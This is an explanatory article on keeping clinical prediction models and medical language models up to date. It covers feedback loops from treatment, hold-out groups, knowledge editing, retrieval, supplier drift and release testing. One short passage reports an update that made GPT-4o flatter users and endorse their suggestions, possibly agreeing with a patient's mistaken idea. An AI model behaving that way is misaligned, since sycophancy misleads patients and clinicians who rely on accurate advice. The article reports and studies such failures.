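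The system also abstained unevenly, withholding more than 10% of weekly predictions for 8.4% of children from lower-income households and 5.3% of those from higher-income households. According to the text, abstention affected boys more than girls, but the second table lists 5.9% for boys and 6.8% for girls.

Abstaining on unfamiliar patients doesn't prevent flips among familiar patients whose risk is close to the threshold. A team could catch some of these flips by fitting several models to resampled data and withholding a prediction when the models disagree. Depending on which of the diabetes study's figures is right, a rule like this could affect from a tenth to a third of the children at some point.

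## When the model's own use changes the data it learns from

An update can also change a model's predictions because the previous version helped patients. If a model flags patients who are likely to die and treatment saves many of them, the hospital's records will show that most such patients survive. A model refitted to those records will predict a low risk of death for similar patients, even though many of the earlier ones survived only because they were treated.

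Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of death without treatment, and treatment halves that risk. Doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 30%, and leave these patients untreated if their predicted risk is lower. The hospital refits the model each year on the latest year's patients.

| Year | Predicted risk | Treated? | Share who die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | No | 40% |
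| 3 | 40% | Yes | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | No | 40% |

Every other year, 200 more patients in each 1,000 die than if the hospital had kept the original model. Refitting on more patients would not help, because sampling noise does not cause the problem. Each refitted model correctly estimates the risk under the care its patients received, including treatment prompted by the previous model, but doctors read that estimate as the risk of leaving a patient untreated.

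Refitting on all the data so far would make the predictions steadier, but treatment would still stop and start. If the records begin with one untreated year of the same size, the predicted risk stays between 26.7% and 30% from the second year on. That is close enough to the treatment threshold that treatment stops every other year, starting in the third.

Predictions that influence their own outcomes are called performative. Acting on such a prediction can prevent the outcome or bring it about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts a readmission model, whose warnings lead to care that keeps patients out of hospital, with a mortality model, whose warnings lead doctors to withdraw life support.

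### Settling down or swinging back and forth

Real doctors don't all change their decisions at exactly 30%. Let s be the share of patients they treat at a given predicted risk. In the example, the next version of the model will predict:

next prediction = 0.4 − 0.2 × s

Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, analysed loops of this kind, in which a higher predicted risk always leads to more intervention. They proved that the predictions eventually either settle at a single value or alternate between two. Here, they settle if each extra percentage point of predicted risk leads doctors to increase the share of patients treated by less than five points. If the share treated equals the predicted risk, successive versions predict 40%, 32% and 33.6%, and eventually settle at 33.3%.

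The model then correctly predicts the results of its own use, but the risk without treatment is still 40%. Settling doesn't guarantee good care either. In one of Liley's examples, using the settled model spread treatment across high-risk and low-risk patients, and 42.8% had the bad outcome. Treating only the high-risk half would have lowered this to 42.3% at the same cost.

The loop can also make a better type of model look worse. Liley and colleagues compared a crude model, which gave every patient one of two risks, with a logistic regression. Without interventions, the crude model's average error was 12.4 percentage points and the regression's was 5.6. But when the regression was fitted to data from patients treated according to the crude model, its error was 19.7 points. A hospital that compared this error with the crude model's original 12.4 points might keep the crude model.

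### Why a successful model looks as if it has decayed

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, the model flags 200, who have a 40% risk without treatment. The other 800 have a 10% risk. Treatment again halves the flagged patients' risk.

| Measure | Nobody acts on the model | Doctors treat flagged patients |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 160 | 120 |
| Share of flagged patients who die | 40% | 20% |
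| Share of deaths the model had flagged | 50% | 33% |
| AUROC | 0.68 | 0.58 |

Use of the model has saved 40 lives, and it still identifies high-risk patients as well as it did before. But an alarm that compares its predictions with outcomes would signal drift, and after an automatic refit, high-risk patients would no longer receive the treatment. Feng and colleagues warn that the more effective an AI model is, the faster it will appear to degrade.

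Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated the effect with a published model based on hospital records. They simulated extra treatment for flagged patients by changing some recorded outcomes from bad to good. The AUROC fell substantially as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model's real ability had not changed.

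A stable AUROC can be just as misleading. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can keep its good discrimination while its use harms patients. It also shows that a model well calibrated both before and after deployment is not useful for treatment decisions. In the example, if 40% of flagged patients still died after doctors began using the model, its use would not have lowered their risk.

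### Simulations with intensive-care records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated predictions that come true because doctors believe them. For example, a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors switch to palliative care, and the patient dies. They used 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital from 1996 to 2019. In the new data for each update, they changed the outcome to death for survivors the model had flagged as likely to die. They also reset the threshold for flagging patients each time to keep the false positive rate, the share of survivors flagged, at 20%.

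With logistic regression, the false positive rate on test patients with unaltered records kept rising over 50 updates, while the AUROC stayed stable. The falsely recorded deaths raised predicted risks without much changing how patients ranked by risk. Resetting the threshold did not solve the problem because many false alarms appeared correct in the altered records.

Refitting on all the data so far slowed the rise, since the original records were still correct. Refitting on the past year alone was among the worst strategies. But even refitting on all the data could be worse than not updating. With the loop in place, random forests refitted this way had a lower AUROC than one trained on data up to 1997 and then locked. Without the loop, the updated forests were much better than the locked one.

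Adam and colleagues call their simulation a worst-case analysis. About 10% of the patients died, so if doctors acted on every false alarm at a 20% false positive rate, deaths would rise to 28% of patients, which a hospital would notice. When the simulated doctors trusted the model less, the false positive rate rose more slowly.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to simulate treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. For one model, which predicted death after admission to intensive care, they divided the records into ten periods and retrained the model after each. They always set the threshold to catch 90% of deaths. In the mildest scenario, doctors prevented 5% of the deaths that the model correctly predicted.

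After one retraining, the AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.82 without the loop. Specificity, the share of survivors the model does not flag, was 0.27 instead of 0.44. Among 900 survivors, that means 657 false alarms instead of 504. The final published study found a 9% to 39% loss of specificity, according to HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* (2023).

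These losses are surprisingly large for so few changed records. If 100 of 1,000 patients die and the model catches 90 of them, preventing 5% of those 90 deaths changes four or five outcomes. The simulation also assumed that 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive would die of neglect, which changes about four more.

Average specificity over all the retrainings fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when doctors prevented 5% of the predicted deaths, and to 0.41 when they prevented 50%. Ten times as much prevention made the loss only about 60% larger, so much of the loss may come from the assumed neglect or another feature of the simulation. The researchers also seem to have tested the models on altered records, so part of the drop may be the false appearance of decay described above.

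Using one model can also change the data another model learns from. Vaid and colleagues simulated a kidney injury model whose use prevented some later deaths, then trained a new mortality model on the resulting records. Of the 1,074 deaths in the original training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When the simulated doctors prevented half of the correctly predicted kidney injuries, 185 of those deaths no longer appeared in the records, and the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.54. A team that updates one model therefore needs to know which other models the hospital was using.

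### Recording treatments and estimating their effect

In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to track which patients have been affected by a model's predictions. Once a hospital has this record, the simplest remedy is to leave those patients' data out of the next update.

In Adam's simulation, dropping every flagged patient from the new data worked almost as well as removing exactly the false labels. But dropping them improved the AUROC even without a feedback loop, so the result may be specific to those data. In Vaid's simulations, dropping patients whose doctors had acted on a prediction did not fully restore performance. Dropping these patients also removes many of the high-risk cases that are most important for training a model.

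Fitting the model only to untreated patients has a related flaw, because doctors choose whom to treat. Suppose half the flagged patients look sicker to doctors in ways the model's inputs don't capture. Without treatment, their risk of death is 60% and the others' is 20%, so the model predicts 40% for everyone. If doctors treat only the sicker half, 30% of those treated die. A model fitted to the untreated patients would then predict 20% for the whole group.

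Adding treatment as a feature doesn't solve this either. The refitted model would learn that treated patients have a 50% higher risk, although treatment halves it. Ansari and colleagues warn that adding this feature can widen the gap between predictions and outcomes. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) instead tests adding the prediction that doctors had already seen. Adding it could make a model much more accurate, but the paper cautions that a model built to maximize accuracy may still lead to too much or too little treatment.

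A causal correction requires a separate estimate of the treatment's effect. If a randomized trial shows that treatment halves the risk of death, the team can double the treated patients' 30% death rate to get the 60% risk they would have had without treatment. Averaging this with the 20% for the other half of the patients gives the correct 40%.

Ansari and colleagues use the same idea to correct performance measures. They first estimate how much the model's use has changed the overall death rate:

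effect of model = (effect of treatment × share treated now) − (effect of treatment × share treated before)

Each effect is an average over the patients treated in that period. In the example with 1,000 patients, treatment lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points, and the share treated rises from 0 to 20%. The effect of the model is therefore −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04. The corrected share of flagged patients who would have died is:

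0.20 + 0.04/0.20 = 0.40

This is the true untreated risk, so the corrected measure shows no decay.

In simulations, raising the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points made the observed share of flagged patients who had the outcome about 65% too low, while the method's corrected estimates stayed close to the truth. These simulations satisfied the method's main assumptions, which a hospital can't fully check. The method requires an estimate of the treatment's effect that isn't biased by hidden differences between treated and untreated patients. It also assumes that each patient gets one prediction and that the model influences doctors only through alerts. The method corrects only the measured performance, so a team that wants to refit the model still needs corrected outcomes for training.

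Another obstacle is that hospitals often can't tell which treatments a model prompted. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) point out that a surgeon may weigh a risk score alongside many other facts, so nobody can say how much the score influenced the decision to operate. Liley and colleagues suggest setting a fixed response to the score in advance, such as stopping a certain drug whenever the predicted risk exceeds 50%. This makes the score's effect easier to model but leaves doctors less room for judgement.

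### Keeping some patients outside the model's influence

A hospital can avoid estimating treatment effects by withholding the model's predictions for a randomly chosen hold-out group of patients. These patients can still receive every treatment, but their doctors decide without seeing the predictions. The hospital then updates the model using only this group's data, so that the model keeps predicting risk under usual care.

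Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients a year whose risk of death without treatment is 40%, and it withholds the score from the doctors of 100 of them. If nobody would treat these 100 without the score, about 20 more of them die than if their doctors had used it. The 95% confidence interval for their risk would run from about 30% to 50%, which is narrow enough to show that the untreated risk has not fallen to 20%.

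A full refit may need thousands of patients, so a small hold-out group is better suited to recalibration. Another option is to leave the model alone. In this example, doing so causes no deaths, because the untreated risk never changes and the original model stays correct. A hold-out group is justified only if real drift would otherwise do more harm than the hold-out itself.

Withdrawing the model for everyone is simpler to organize. About five weeks without it would also provide 100 patients, with the same 20 additional deaths. But all the data would come from one season, and an outbreak in those weeks could distort them. Doctors may also keep treating the kinds of patients they learned to worry about from using the model, so care might not return to what it was before the model. Withdrawal is easier to justify when the hospital already suspects that the model is failing, because patients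 then lose less.

### Is it right to withhold a useful model?

The main objection to both methods is that a doctor should use whatever helps the patient. Ansari and colleagues add that once a model is part of standard care, withholding its predictions may put patients at risk or unfairly leave them with fewer resources. Held-out patients bear this risk mainly for the benefit of others.

Chislett and colleagues reply that having no hold-out group also harms patients. If updates learn from contaminated data, the model will underestimate the risk of the people it was meant to protect, and the harm can keep growing. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) also defends hold-out groups, mainly because many settings have no workable alternative. It concedes that if it is unacceptable for even one patient to go without a score, the hospital must settle for a less accurate model.

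UK hospitals don't need a patient's consent to use a prediction model, but Chislett and colleagues say that withholding one from a patient for other people's benefit may ethically require it. Volunteers are unlikely to represent all patients, though, so a model updated on their data could be less accurate for groups that rarely volunteer. Selecting patients at random without consent gives better data and spreads the burden more fairly, but takes away the patient's choice. Withholding the model from whole hospitals chosen at random gives everyone in one hospital the same care, but makes care depend on where a patient lives. Even consent would not justify exposing patients to serious harm.

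The case for a hold-out group therefore depends on how much the model helps patients. If no trial has shown that it improves outcomes, held-out patients may lose nothing, and comparing them with the others would show whether the model works. If a missed warning could kill, as in the example above, withholding predictions is very hard to defend. A hospital with good treatment records and a reliable trial of the treatment should then try causal correction first. Without them, keeping the old model may be safer than refitting it to outcomes it helped change.

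## Updating medical language models

The models described so far learned from patients' records, whereas a large language model learns mainly from text, by predicting the next word in billions of passages from journals, textbooks and websites. Updating it therefore often means changing what it has learned about a guideline or a drug warning. The model's knowledge of one guideline is spread over billions of weights that also store its knowledge of every other subject. A hospital that rents the model from a supplier may also have no access to those weights.

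Intensive-care doctors once used insulin to keep critically ill patients' blood glucose close to normal because early evidence suggested a benefit. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a later trial, NICE-SUGAR, found that this increased mortality. The trial compared a target of 81–108 mg/dL with one of 180 or less. For a ventilated patient with a glucose of 150, the old advice is to give insulin and the new advice is to hold off. An update to a medical language model should change that answer however a doctor words the question, without changing the targets for diabetic outpatients. The studies below mostly used other questions, so this example only illustrates how each method works.

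### How much outdated advice models give

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, collected 512 questions on which systematic reviews had changed their conclusion. One question was whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The evidence was insufficient in 2011 but supported the treatment by 2019. Eight models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, gave the outdated answer 32% to 41% of the time. Random guessing among the three possible answers would give the outdated one 33% of the time.

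Two other findings from the same study are stronger evidence. On a larger set of 16,501 questions, average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. In the public training data of OLMo 2, older reviews appeared more often than recent ones, so the model had more chances to learn them.

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 721 multiple-choice questions based on real guideline changes. GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the superseded one 15%. Accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden drop where a model's training data ended.

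Newer models do better, though their accuracy varies widely. Between July and October 2026, *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about current Australian rules in areas such as prescribing, billing and vaccination. When the models were given no documents, accuracy ranged from 51.5% for Llama 4 Maverick to 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra Pro, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 86.1%. Most models rarely declined to answer, so nearly all their errors were confident wrong answers. Epstein notes that a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model had learned an older rule or no rule at all.

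### Further training on medical text

The most direct way to update a model is to continue its original training on newer articles and guidelines. But next-word prediction rewards whatever is common in the text. Suppose 1,000 older passages recommend tight glucose control and 100 newer ones recommend a higher target. A model that matched these frequencies would give the new advice about 9% of the time, unless something in the question pointed to a date. Repeating the new passages would raise that share but also increase the risk of overfitting and of forgetting other subjects.

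Further training on medical text doesn't seem to make a model's answers current. Vladika and colleagues tested PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, which had further training on biomedical papers. Both gave outdated answers 37% of the time, no better than the general models. But they started from older and smaller models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra training.

MedGemma-4B is a medical version of Google's Gemma 3. In Guan, Jin and colleagues' test, it chose the current recommendation 60.1% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the general Gemma-3-4B. It also chose the outdated recommendation slightly more often (25.0% against 22.7%). With 721 questions, chance could explain either difference. Both models almost never chose "I don't know", so the medical version was no more cautious. MedGemma's developers were not specifically trying to teach it recent guideline changes, so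 a targeted update might do better.

Forgetting the old guideline completely would also be a problem, because a doctor reviewing a death from before the glucose reversal needs to know what the advice was at the time. Guan, Jin and colleagues found that models recalled earlier guidelines only 25% to 54% as accurately as current ones. A good update would keep the old advice and attach a date to it.

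### Fine-tuning small added modules

Training all the weights of a large model is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices:

new W = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain only 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A team can remove the module and get the old model back exactly. But while the module is in place, it affects how the model handles every question, so freezing W doesn't protect unrelated knowledge. Training the module on the new glucose target could also shift the advice for outpatients.

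Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, measured this damage with questions from medical exams. They taught a model the right answer to a question it had got wrong, then tested it on that question, on a new clinical scenario that needed the same fact, and on an unrelated question. After a single LoRA update, Llama 3.1-8B answered 47% of the taught questions and 42% of the new scenarios correctly. It answered only 71% of the unrelated questions correctly, though it had got all of them right before. When the researchers updated the model repeatedly, accuracy fell to nearly zero after 50 to 100 updates. That is worse than guessing, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

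Wu and colleagues had more success with direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the current answer relative to the outdated one. Their test used 195 recommendations on HIV and diabetes, each paired with an invented "outdated" version that contradicted it. Before any update, GPT-4o accepted 90% of the current recommendations but rejected only 40% of the outdated ones. A model that agreed with everything would accept all the current recommendations and reject none of the outdated ones, so the acceptance rate alone is a poor measure of how current a model is.

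The researchers could not fine-tune every model, because suppliers don't release the weights of some. In the others, preference training made the models endorse contradictory advice less often and improved their overall agreement with current guidelines. The training seems to have covered the same recommendations as the test scenarios, so the results show that the models could apply advice they were trained on. The scores don't measure unrelated medical knowledge, where Chen and colleagues found the losses.

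### Editing single facts

Knowledge editing tries to change one fact directly. Many methods treat a layer of the network as a memory in which a pattern k, such as "glucose target in intensive care", produces a stored value Wk. To make the pattern k* produce a new value v*, a simple version of the edit is:

new W = W + (v* − Wk*) × k*ᵀ / (k* · k*)

The output for any other pattern k then shifts by the same correction multiplied by (k* · k)/(k* · k*), which measures how much k overlaps with k*. If "glucose target after heart surgery" has an overlap of 0.9, it gets 90% of the correction, as it should. If "glucose target for outpatients" has an overlap of 0.3, it gets 30% of the correction, although it should get none. Overlap therefore extends an edit to new wordings of the same fact, but it also changes other facts that were already correct.

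Small disturbances also add up. If each of 100 edits shifts an unrelated fact by 5% of a full correction in a random direction, the total shift is about half a correction (0.05 × √100).

Chen and colleagues compared several editing methods with LoRA. These are the percentages of questions from Indian medical entrance exams that Llama 3.1-8B answered correctly after single edits.

| Method | Taught question | New scenario | Unrelated question |
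|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 46.6 | 41.6 | 70.8 |
| ROME | 32.7 | 29.6 | 61.6 |
| MEMIT | 28.3 | 25.2 | 64.8 |
| GRACE | 36.0 | 29.2 | 80.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.9 | 31.2 | 86.7 |

The exam questions have four options, so a model whose answers were simply randomized by an edit would get about 25% of the taught questions right. MEMIT did little better. Some of the loss on unrelated questions may be less serious than it looks, because a few of the earlier right answers were probably lucky guesses that any small disturbance could change.

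The differences between the methods became clearer after many edits. After 50 edits with MEMIT, Llama 3.1-8B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 77.9% to zero, and the model produced strings of random punctuation. AlphaEdit restricts each change to directions that should not affect a sample of existing knowledge. After 100 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama scored 76.5% on GSM8K, but its accuracy on other medical subjects fell by 9.5%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell by 28.3%.

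TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions, was the closest thing to a safety test in that study. Llama 3.1-8B's score fell from 54.1% to 47.9% after 100 MEMIT edits and stayed at about 55% with AlphaEdit. The general tests didn't cover whether an edited model still refuses dangerous requests or tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, so a hospital would have to check this itself.

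Teaching the model an explanation along with the edited answer improved results by 6% to 11% on average, depending on the model. For the glucose target, the explanation might be that tight control increased mortality. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) describes a form of fine-tuning that changes only chosen parts of the network. This method made 930 medical edits in three models while preserving their general abilities, and it outperformed two competing methods, so fine-tuning does not always lead to the collapse seen with LoRA.

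Chen and colleagues tested only models with 3 to 8 billion weights, all released in 2024. Their edits corrected exam errors instead of replacing outdated guidelines. A new guideline may also change dozens of linked recommendations at once, but according to *MedREK* (2025), most medical editing methods handle one fact at a time.

### Leaving the weights alone and supplying documents

Retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, leaves the model unchanged. When a doctor asks a question, the system searches a collection of documents and adds the most relevant passages to the prompt. To update advice on glucose, for example, the hospital adds the new guideline to the collection. When no passages are retrieved, the model behaves exactly as before, with the same general abilities and safety behaviour.

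In Epstein's test, the models answered each question first without the relevant rule and then with its exact text supplied. In 791 cases, a model got at least one of the two answers wrong. Supplying the rule corrected the answer in 684 of these cases (86%), left it wrong in 81, and changed it from right to wrong in 26. That is about 26 corrections for each new error. A real system would do worse because it has to find the passage first.

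Applying a changed guideline in full is harder. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models the old recommendation and the new guideline text for 1,709 real revisions. Another model, GPT-5, graded the answers. These are the results for three of the models.

| Model | Recognized the change | Clinically correct | Applied it fully |
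|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

An incomplete answer about glucose might give the new target but omit that it applies only to critically ill patients. Two clinicians reviewed 300 of Qwen3-4B's answers, not chosen at random, and found 144 that applied the change incompletely, 61 of which were clinically wrong. Telling the model to prioritize the new evidence reduced the share of answers that kept outdated content from 5.9% to 4.3%, but barely changed how often it applied a revision fully. The prompt also contained the old recommendation, so the outdated content may have come from the prompt rather than the model's weights.

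### When documents conflict with memory or with each other

In Wu and colleagues' test, retrieval made every model more likely to accept current recommendations, but it made two small models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3-8B, worse at rejecting outdated ones. Llama-3-8B's conflict ratio, a measure of how often a model endorses contradictory advice, rose from 0.45 to 0.70. A passage on glucose control in intensive care may resemble both the old and the new advice, which may lead a weak model to endorse either. Combining preference training with retrieval reduced the ratio to 0.26, lower than with either method alone. This suggests that some training can teach a model how to use documents, even if the facts stay outside its weights.

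Firmly learned answers are especially hard to displace. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) used 1,000 non-medical questions for which the supplied document contradicted the model's remembered answer. Plain retrieval resolved 8.4% of these conflicts, and a method that estimates how much the sources disagree resolved 54.2%. Epstein's success rate was much higher, probably because the models were stronger, the passages were exact, and many errors came from missing knowledge rather than a firmly learned older rule.

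Documents can also contradict one another. Guan, Jin and colleagues gave two models search tools and measured how their accuracy on current guidelines changed. GPT-5's accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points with one toolset and fell by 3.2 with another, while GPT-4.1's moved by about one point in either direction. In one failure, the system found the correct guideline, but a web search added other documents that may have conflicted with it, and the final answer was wrong. *CLEAR* (2026) proposes keeping the answers from memory, local documents and live search separate until a final step compares them. For the glucose question, this would at least expose the disagreement.

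### When the supplier changes the model

A language model's behaviour can change even when the hospital using it changes nothing, because the supplier may update the model without announcing it. *Human-anchored longitudinal comparison of generative AI with a bias-calibrated LLM-as-judge* calls this service drift.

One possible medical example is the radiology exam mentioned earlier, on which GPT-4 changed 25.5% of its answers within months. *Performance of GPT-4 on the American College of Radiology In-training Examination* (Payne, Purohit and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4's accuracy was 58.5% at first and did not change, and that fine-tuning did not raise it. The exam has 106 questions, according to *Comparative Analysis of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini Advanced Performance*, which reused it, so GPT-4 changed 27 answers. If the number of correct answers stayed exactly the same, as many answers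 went from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so at most 13 right answers became wrong.

Guan, Bates and Zhou cite this study as evidence of performance drift and mention that OpenAI may have improved other qualities at the expense of diagnosis. But accuracy was unchanged, so the study shows no decline to explain. An update may not have caused the changed answers either, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If an unchanged model gave one answer 85% of the time and another 15% of the time, two runs on the same day would disagree on 25.5% of questions (2 × 0.85 × 0.15). *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* notes the converse problem that repeating questions months later can't measure randomness, because the supplier may have changed the model. Separating randomness from the effects of an update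 requires several runs on each date.

Other repeat tests point in different directions:

- GPT-4 gave identical results when researchers repeated an analysis of heart MRI reports in July and August 2023.
- On inflammatory bowel disease, ChatGPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy was 90.2% at first, 92.2% after 15 days and 84.3% after 180. The percentages fit a set of 51 questions, so the final drop amounts to three answers.
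- Over about a year, Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT changed their advice in 7, 5 and 4 of 12 scenarios about thyroid nodules and cancer. Some changes moved towards the guidelines and others moved away.

Dated versions give clearer evidence because researchers know which model they are testing. *Same Name, Moving Target* (Zhang, 2026) cites a test of identifying prime numbers in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. Zhang worries that a review pooling studies of "GPT-4" may be averaging several different models. Updates can also improve accuracy. On the radiology exam, the later GPT-4o got 74 of the 106 questions right, compared with GPT-4's 62.

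Updates can also change a model's safety behaviour. One update made GPT-4o so agreeable that it flattered users and endorsed their suggestions. *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* warns that such a model might agree with a patient's mistaken idea. The fault appeared in the chat product but never in the API, the interface through which other software uses the model.

### What version pinning solves

Version pinning means requesting the same dated version of a model every time. It prevents the supplier from replacing the model without the hospital noticing, and lets the hospital test the next version before switching. Running an open-weight model on the hospital's own computers gives even more control, because no supplier can change or withdraw it.

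Pinning a model version isn't always possible, because suppliers routinely update proprietary models without offering a locked or archived version, as *Large Language Model–Based Agents for Physical Activity and Cognitive Training* reports. In *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel*, Harada (2026) found that the consumer version of ChatGPT 5.4 showed no stable build number. Harada proposes rerunning a fixed set of questions after each known update and comparing the answers with a stored baseline. The trial questions asked the model to compare the "hardness" of materials and of ideas such as justice and death. The model answered consistently within one session, but Harada has not yet shown that the questions can detect an update. A hospital could add questions with direct clinical consequences, like the one about a glucose of 150.

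A pinned model has the same weaknesses as any locked model. A version pinned before the reversal on tight glucose control would keep recommending it unless the hospital supplied the new guideline. Pinning also doesn't remove random variation between answers or help when the hospital changes. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* lists new laboratory analysers and reference ranges among the local changes that need their own checks.

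### A telemedicine system with frozen weights

A model with fixed weights can also use past patients' cases instead of documents. Chowhan, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Internal Validation of an AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support System*, describe a telemedicine service in rural Rajasthan, India. Its classifier, TabPFN, is a neural network for tables of data, not a language model. It assigns each patient to one of 21 disease categories using a store of past cases with doctors' diagnoses. The main weights stay frozen, and each saved correction updates the store immediately. Once the store reaches 8,000 cases, the oldest ones are dropped.

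The store grew from 2,000 cases to 4,401 during the study. Accuracy was 86.5% with 3,000 cases, 87.0% with 4,000 and 87.1% with all 4,401, compared with 87.2% for full retraining. The researchers say that the design inherently reduces catastrophic forgetting, but these results don't test that because the store had not yet dropped any cases, so by the end it contained the same cases used for full retraining. The result for 8,000 cases was a projection.

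Forgetting would begin when the store fills up. The service collected its cases in about seven months, so a full store of 8,000 would cover roughly 13 months. A disease category with four cases in the study would then have about seven, and an unusual outbreak would disappear from the store after little more than a year. Freezing the weights doesn't solve this same window problem. Dropping the oldest case in each category, instead of the oldest overall, would protect rare diseases better but keep some outdated diagnoses for longer.

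The store can also preserve the system's mistakes. Doctors saw the AI's suggestion before recording their diagnosis, and no independent panel reviewed the diagnoses. If a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion, the case enters the store as verified and makes the same suggestion more likely for the next similar patient.

### Choosing what a fixed model consults

If a model's weights stay fixed, the stability-plasticity dilemma applies instead to the choice of documents and cases it is given. A collection that keeps everything will contain both the early studies that favoured tight glucose control and NICE-SUGAR, the 2009 trial that overturned them. A rule that removes anything older than five years would delete NICE-SUGAR along with the early studies, and might keep a recent article that repeats the old advice.

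Guidelines are easier to manage than patients' records in one respect, because a new version often cites the one it replaces. A librarian can then mark the old document as superseded and keep it for questions about past care, but someone still has to notice the new version. Epstein's benchmark used an automated check to reopen each source and confirm the quoted sentence, but one of its answers, on acute rheumatic fever, still went out of date. Such a check can't detect a new guideline published at a different address.

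Changing the collection of documents that a model searches also updates the medical system, even if the model stays the same. *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition* recommends repeating the affected tests when the clinical guidance, documents or search method changes. For the glucose guideline, a hospital could test intensive-care questions in several wordings, along with outpatient questions whose answers should not change.

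On present evidence, retrieval is better than training for facts that a document states clearly. Its errors are easier to trace, and a hospital can withdraw a bad document without disturbing the rest of the model's knowledge. Training remains useful for what documents can't supply, such as the ability to apply a revised recommendation in full.

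## Testing and approving updates

A team that changes a model's intercept, a network's weights or a collection of guidelines needs evidence that the new version is better before patients depend on it. A single overall score can hide worse performance for some patients, so the team needs several tests.

### Tests before release

Suppose a hospital has refitted its model of death in hospital. It could make these four checks, with invented pass rules.

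| Property | Test patients | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plasticity | Patients admitted after the new training data end | Better calibrated than the old version |
| Retention | A fixed set of earlier patients | AUROC at most 0.01 lower |
| Consistency | Both sets | At most 3% of predictions flip, and more flips correct errors than introduce them |
| Performance by group | Each sex, age group and major disease | Share of deaths flagged at most 5 percentage points lower |

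The rules for retention and patient groups are non-inferiority tests, which allow a loss up to a set margin. The new version passes only if the confidence interval rules out a larger loss. Finding no significant difference in a small test isn't enough.

Ruling out a loss takes many patients. Suppose the two versions are equally good but disagree about 10% of the patients who die. To have an 80% chance of passing the group rule, the new version must be tested on about 250 deaths per group. At a death rate of 10%, that means 2,500 patients per group. If a disease has only 20 known cases and the new version makes no new errors on them, its true rate of new errors could still be 14%. Doctors could review every flipped case of such a disease by hand.

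Requiring an update to pass in every group can also block good updates. If a new version is exactly as good as the old one and has an 80% chance of passing in each of ten separate groups, it has only an 11% chance of passing in all ten (0.8¹⁰).

### Test sets that become outdated or overused

A fixed test set lets a team compare every version of a model on the same patients. But the set becomes outdated as treatments change, and versions that have correctly adapted then score worse. The team can replace outdated cases with newer ones, then run both the old and new versions on the revised set so their scores remain comparable.

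Repeated testing can also let a bad update through. If each bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes in 20 independent attempts is 64%. Reusing the same patients adds another risk, because developers learn which changes raise the score on those patients. A team can reduce both risks by limiting the number of attempts, hiding the test outcomes from developers and using new patients for the final test.

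### Silent running, staged release and rollback

In silent running, the new version makes predictions for current patients alongside the old one, but doctors see only the old version's predictions. This can reveal faults that don't show up in stored records, such as blood results that arrive too late or a surge in alerts.

Comparing outcomes during silent running can mislead, because doctors still act on the old version. Suppose each version flags 100 patients that the other doesn't, all with a 40% risk of death that treatment would halve. Doctors treat only the patients flagged by the old version, so 20 of them die, while 40 of those flagged only by the new version die. The new version appears twice as good at identifying patients who will die, although the two are equally good.

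A staged release then gives the new version to one ward or a random tenth of patients. A short staged release can catch a large drop in performance but not a small one. In a hospital with 1,000 admissions a week and a 10% death rate, a tenth of patients includes about 10 deaths a week. If the share of deaths the model flagged fell from 80% to 60%, the number missed in four weeks would double from 8 to 16, which staff would probably notice. Reliably detecting a fall from 80% to 75% would take about 400 deaths, or 40 weeks.

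Rollback means returning to the previous version. The team should decide in advance which results would trigger it and keep the old version in working order. Rollback may be impossible if the hospital has since changed its diagnosis codes or laboratory units. Rolling back also flips many predictions a second time, so staff need to know about it.

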